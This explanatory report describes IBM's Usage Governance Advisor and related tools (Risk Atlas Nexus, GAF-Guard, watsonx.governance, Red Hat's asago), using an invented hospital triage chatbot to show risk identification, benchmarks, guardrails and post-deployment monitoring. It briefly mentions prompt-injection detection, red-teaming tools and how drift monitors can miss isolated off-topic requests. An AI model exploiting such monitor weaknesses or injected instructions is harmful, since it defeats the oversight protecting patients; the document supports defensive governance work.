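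The Atlas has entries for both problems, one for unrepresentative testing and one for "incorrect risk testing", which Bagehorn and colleagues define as using a measure that captures the wrong risk or only part of the right one. The hospital could reduce both risks by adding a test based on realistic patient conversations.

The tool will propose fewer additional tests for models the organisation has already assessed, and it may also have records of how they behaved in use. This could favour those models over newer ones that nobody has tested.

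When the tool compares the developers' chosen model with alternatives, called challenger models, it can list the chosen model's strengths and weaknesses. In the invented example, the list would show the hospital that model A is weak on privacy, which is not apparent from the total of 0.4. The risk officers could then decide whether slightly fewer hallucinations are worth that weakness.

Neither paper reports a test of the recommendations. Daly and colleagues didn't compare the tool's choices with those of experienced risk officers, or check whether the models it ranked highest caused fewer problems in use.

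## Recommended safeguards and the tool's place in IBM's governance software

Even the best-scoring model carries some of the listed risks. For each remaining risk, the Usage Governance Advisor can recommend a guardrail, which runs automatically alongside the model, or an action for people to take.

### Measuring what a guardrail does

The tool links risks to guardrails as well as to tests. In the preprint, Daly and colleagues describe a way to check whether a guardrail helps. The organisation runs a benchmark on the model, then repeats it with a filter on the model's answers. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the filter would help in use.

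Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 test prompts through its triage chatbot and gets 40 toxic replies. With the filter on, only 6 get through, so the filter has stopped 85% of them. But a toxicity score doesn't measure how many harmless replies the filter also blocks. If it blocked 90 of the other 960, about one in eleven harmless replies would never reach a patient. A filter for sexual content could easily block answers about contraception, so the hospital would also need to test the filter on replies that should get through.

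The preprint reports no before-and-after scores for any guardrail. The method also covers only risks that appear in the model's answers. For example, a filter can't detect whether the developer had permission to use the training data, so a person has to check.

### Actions for people to carry out

The developers compiled the recommended actions by hand. Each recommendation includes a detected situation, the related risk, and the action to take.

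In one example, a model's developer hasn't disclosed the copyright status of any of the training data. The risk is "data usage rights", and the action is to provide the copyright information. A hospital that uses another company's model would have to get this information from the vendor. If the vendor replied that it had no licence for some of the data, the hospital would have completed the action but confirmed that the problem is real.

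In the other example, nobody has demonstrated the model's limitations. The recommendation has five steps:

1. Ask the developer or provider to demonstrate the limitations.
2. Work out whether they affect the output in the planned use.
3. Put guardrails in place.
4. Assess the model's output with the guardrails on.
5. If the results are unsatisfactory, reconsider using the model for this purpose.

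For the triage chatbot, the developer might show that the model gives poor advice about young children. The hospital expects parents to use the chatbot, so it adds a filter that sends any question about a child to a nurse, then tests whether the filter catches questions that mention "my daughter" but not her age. If the filter misses too many, the hospital may have to drop the chatbot or restrict who can use it.

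Daly and colleagues advise organisations to test the recommended actions in the setting where they will apply, because an action that suits one context may not work in another. Having a nurse review every reply may be practical for a clinic with 30 conversations a day, but not for a national service with 30,000.

### When a risk counts as resolved

An organisation can mark a risk as resolved only after it has put the guardrail into operation, completed the action, or both, and someone has documented and assessed the work. The documentation also lets the organisation check whether the safeguard keeps working over the model's lifetime. For example, if the vendor updates the model, the earlier test of the filter may no longer apply.

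The rule requires an assessment but sets no standard for the result. As worded, the rule could let the hospital mark toxicity as resolved whether the filter stopped 85% of toxic replies or 20%. The hospital would need to set its own threshold in advance, perhaps through the customer policy.

### What IBM carried over into its open-source library

Risk Atlas Nexus, a library IBM introduced in March 2025, has the best-documented connection to the Advisor. All twelve people who wrote the preprint also co-wrote the twenty-author paper that introduced the library. In that paper, Bagehorn and colleagues cite the preprint for its use of language models to help people answer compliance questionnaires. IBM's download page for the library, now named *AI Atlas Nexus*, also lists the preprint as a resource. These references show that IBM reused the ideas, though not necessarily the code.

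Readers can use IBM's *Library convenience methods*, a reference guide to the library's functions, to check which of the Advisor's steps are in the open release.

| Step in the Advisor | Is there a function for it in the library? |
|---|---|
| Draft questionnaire answers from the intent | Yes |
| Identify risks | Yes, directly from the intent |
| Rate the severity of each risk | No, but one function classifies the use as a whole |
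| Find tests for a risk | Yes |
| Find guardrails and actions for a risk | Yes |
| Compare and recommend models | No |
| Mark a risk as resolved | No |

Model recommendation is the largest omission. The download page's summary of the preprint mentions recommending benchmarks, risk assessments and safeguards, but not models, which the preprint's abstract includes. The library's ontology has entries for models and their test results, so a developer could use it to build a model recommender. An optional extension can run ARES, a red-teaming tool that attacks a model the user specifies to find its weaknesses.

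The library offers the same two types of safeguard as the Advisor. Bagehorn and colleagues call the automatic type detectors and give the example of Granite Guardian, an IBM model that checks text for problems such as social bias and prompt injection. For the other type, actions, they drew on recommendations in NIST's risk management framework. This gave them more actions than they could easily have written themselves, but the recommendations are meant for organisations in general and may need more adapting to a particular hospital.

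The link from risks to tests has also expanded. According to the University of Notre Dame, IBM's library now incorporates BenchmarkCards, a benchmark documentation framework that the university's researchers worked on with IBM Research.

In the online demonstration, the user describes an intended use, chooses a judge model and selects one of the nine taxonomies. Vejsbjerg and colleagues use the preprint's description of a medical chatbot, word for word. The resulting list of risks includes "Confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination. Selecting it brings up a definition, related risks in other taxonomies, safeguards and benchmarks, with a diagram of the links between them. The user can then download the results for colleagues to discuss or for developers to build on. An organisation can also add its own taxonomy.

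The demonstration had received more than 5,700 visits by the time of the paper. Vejsbjerg and colleagues also report positive informal feedback, strong interest from customers, and exploratory use of the library in an integration with one of IBM's "flagship products", which they don't name. None of this establishes that any organisation has relied on the library to approve a use of AI.

IBM's *Concepts*, part of the library's documentation, says many of the company's enterprise customers have used the AI Risk Atlas to think about their risks. This claim is about the Atlas itself, a catalogue that companies can read without installing any of the software.

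*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, which IBM has included in the library, comes from an organisation that audits AI systems. The paper argues that IBM's emphasis on automatic detection gives too little weight to governance and process controls, where, in the auditors' experience, many failures begin. This criticism is plausible because even if a detector flags a dangerous reply from the triage chatbot, somebody has to be responsible for reading the alert and contacting the patient. The preprint's five-step example includes this kind of work, but the library can only suggest such steps, and the organisation has to make sure that people follow them.

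### GAF-Guard and monitoring after deployment

In the preprint, Daly and colleagues left real-time monitoring to future work, and four members of the team then built a system that includes it. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a set of software agents, each of which uses a language model or another tool for one part of the process. According to the paper, the questionnaire agent builds on the earlier research on the Advisor. The agents also use functions from Risk Atlas Nexus.

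Before deployment, GAF-Guard follows much the same sequence as the Advisor, with separate agents for the questionnaire and the risks. A person can correct either agent's work, and if they change an answer, the system identifies the risks again.

After deployment, Granite Guardian checks users' prompts and the model's replies for the risks on the list. A separate monitor looks for "drift", which here means prompts that stray from the intended use, such as a patient asking the triage chatbot for help with a tax return. If either monitor finds a problem, another agent notifies the user.

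Tirupathi and colleagues tested several ways of detecting drift, using synthetic prompts from inside and outside software development:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| G-Eval: a judge model scores how well the prompt fits the context | 0.86 |
| Worked examples generated for the particular use | 0.83 |
| Fixed worked examples | 0.66 |

The researchers also tried asking a model directly, without examples or scoring instructions, but it classed every prompt as relevant. Tailoring the examples to the use raised accuracy by 17 percentage points over fixed examples, which supports their decision to tailor them. The three-point gap between the two best methods is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the number of prompts. GAF-Guard includes both of those methods.

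An accuracy of 0.86 means that the best method misclassified about one prompt in seven. At that rate, it would misclassify about 140 messages a day on a chatbot that receives 1,000. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore them. However, the test prompts came from a single field, and a chatbot's real messages could be easier or harder to classify.

The G-Eval monitor also averages its scores over time and compares the average with a threshold that the user sets. Averaging reduces the effect of one odd score, but it can hide a single off-topic request. If nine prompts score 9 out of 10 for relevance and the next scores 0, the average is still 8.1, well within the range that the scoring guide labels "definitely in context". The monitor is therefore better suited to detecting gradual changes in how people use the chatbot than isolated ones.

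Tirupathi and colleagues also tested whether the whole system behaves consistently. They recorded ten runs for one use, handling customer complaints, and had a judge model compare each with a reference run they had prepared by hand. They then used τ-bench, a tool for testing agents, to measure how reliably the system succeeds over repeated attempts at a task. The system scored 0.92 for one attempt and 0.87 for three successes in a row. If failures were independent, the second score would be only about 0.78 (0.92³). The higher score suggests that the failures were concentrated in a few tasks, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

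A high score in this test means the agents followed the reference run closely. It doesn't show that the reference run included every important risk, and Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that GAF-Guard can't guarantee finding them all. They warn that this could be a problem if an organisation uses the system without human feedback. A missed risk would also go unmonitored after deployment, because the monitors look for the risks identified earlier.

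The paper lists two other gaps. GAF-Guard has no dedicated monitors for the guardrails themselves, so it wouldn't directly measure whether the hospital's filter for questions about children was still working. The paper also leaves severity ratings and policy integration to future work, although the earlier Advisor already had a customer policy and a way to rate severity.

### The commercial Model Risk Evaluation Engine

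IBM's commercial product, watsonx.governance, has a component that resembles the Advisor's tests and model comparison. Cassagnol and Hind announced this component, the Model Risk Evaluation Engine, in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*. IBM developed it with its research division. The engine tests language models for a set of risks from the AI Risk Atlas, so that a company can compare models and choose one that suits its tolerance for risk. It works with models on IBM's platform and models from elsewhere. Companies can add their own risks, test data and scoring methods.

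The engine is part of a longer approval process. The product has three questionnaires for identifying risks:

- One covers the planned use, including risks such as prompt injection.
- Another covers the model, including risks such as biased training data.
- A third covers the two together, because a risk such as hallucination can depend on both.

The company then assesses each risk before controls (inherent risk) and after controls (residual risk). It can use the engine's scores in this assessment and save them in the product's Governance Console or export them as a report.

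The engine and the Advisor both use the Atlas, and Michael Hind is an author of both the announcement and the preprint. But the announcement doesn't mention the Advisor, and these similarities don't establish that IBM built the engine from it. Vejsbjerg and colleagues also don't say that the "flagship product" in their exploratory work is watsonx.governance.

The two systems also approach the choice of model differently. The Advisor starts with one intended use and recommends the model with the lowest risk for it. Cassagnol and Hind describe building a risk profile of a model, which can help a company decide what types of use to approve, such as summarisation or classification. This would save work for a company with many similar projects. The third questionnaire matters because a general profile may miss problems that arise only in a particular use.

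### Starting from written policies with asago

On 4 August 2026, Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, announced asago (AI Safety and Governance Orchestration), an open-source project that aims to turn an organisation's written AI policies into tests and safeguards for a system in use. Its partners include IBM Research, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Alan Turing Institute.

Where the Advisor begins with a description of the use, asago begins with policy documents. Stuart Battersby and Alessandro Beltramo set out the initial design in a Red Hat blog post:

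1. Software called the policy mapper extracts risks from the documents and matches them to the AI Risk Atlas.
2. A scenario generator considers which tests would suit the particular AI agent, given those risks.
3. Existing testing tools run the scenarios with synthetic data.
4. A recommender proposes fixes for any failures, starting with guardrails.
5. The organisation applies the fixes and tests the agent again.

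For example, a hospital's policy might forbid chatbots from revealing patient records. The mapper could match this rule to the risk of exposing personal information, and the generator could create a test in which someone pretends to be a patient's relative. But if the policy never mentions over-reliance, the mapper may miss that risk. An assessment that starts from the intended use could still find it, so the two approaches could complement each other.

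The final steps of asago resemble the Advisor's tests of a model with and without a guardrail. Red Hat also plans an audit trail that links each safeguard to the policy clause behind it, while the Advisor records the reasons for approving a use. Neither Red Hat text mentions the Advisor, and the documented connections between the two are the AI Risk Atlas and the involvement of IBM Research.

Red Hat said asago was still in its "project formation phase" at launch. Developers could already try the policy mapping and a separate tool, midojo, which tests whether attackers can manipulate an agent through instructions hidden in the material it reads. Red Hat described the complete path from policy to deployment as a plan, so its statement that asago cuts deployment time "from months to days" was a goal rather than a measured result.
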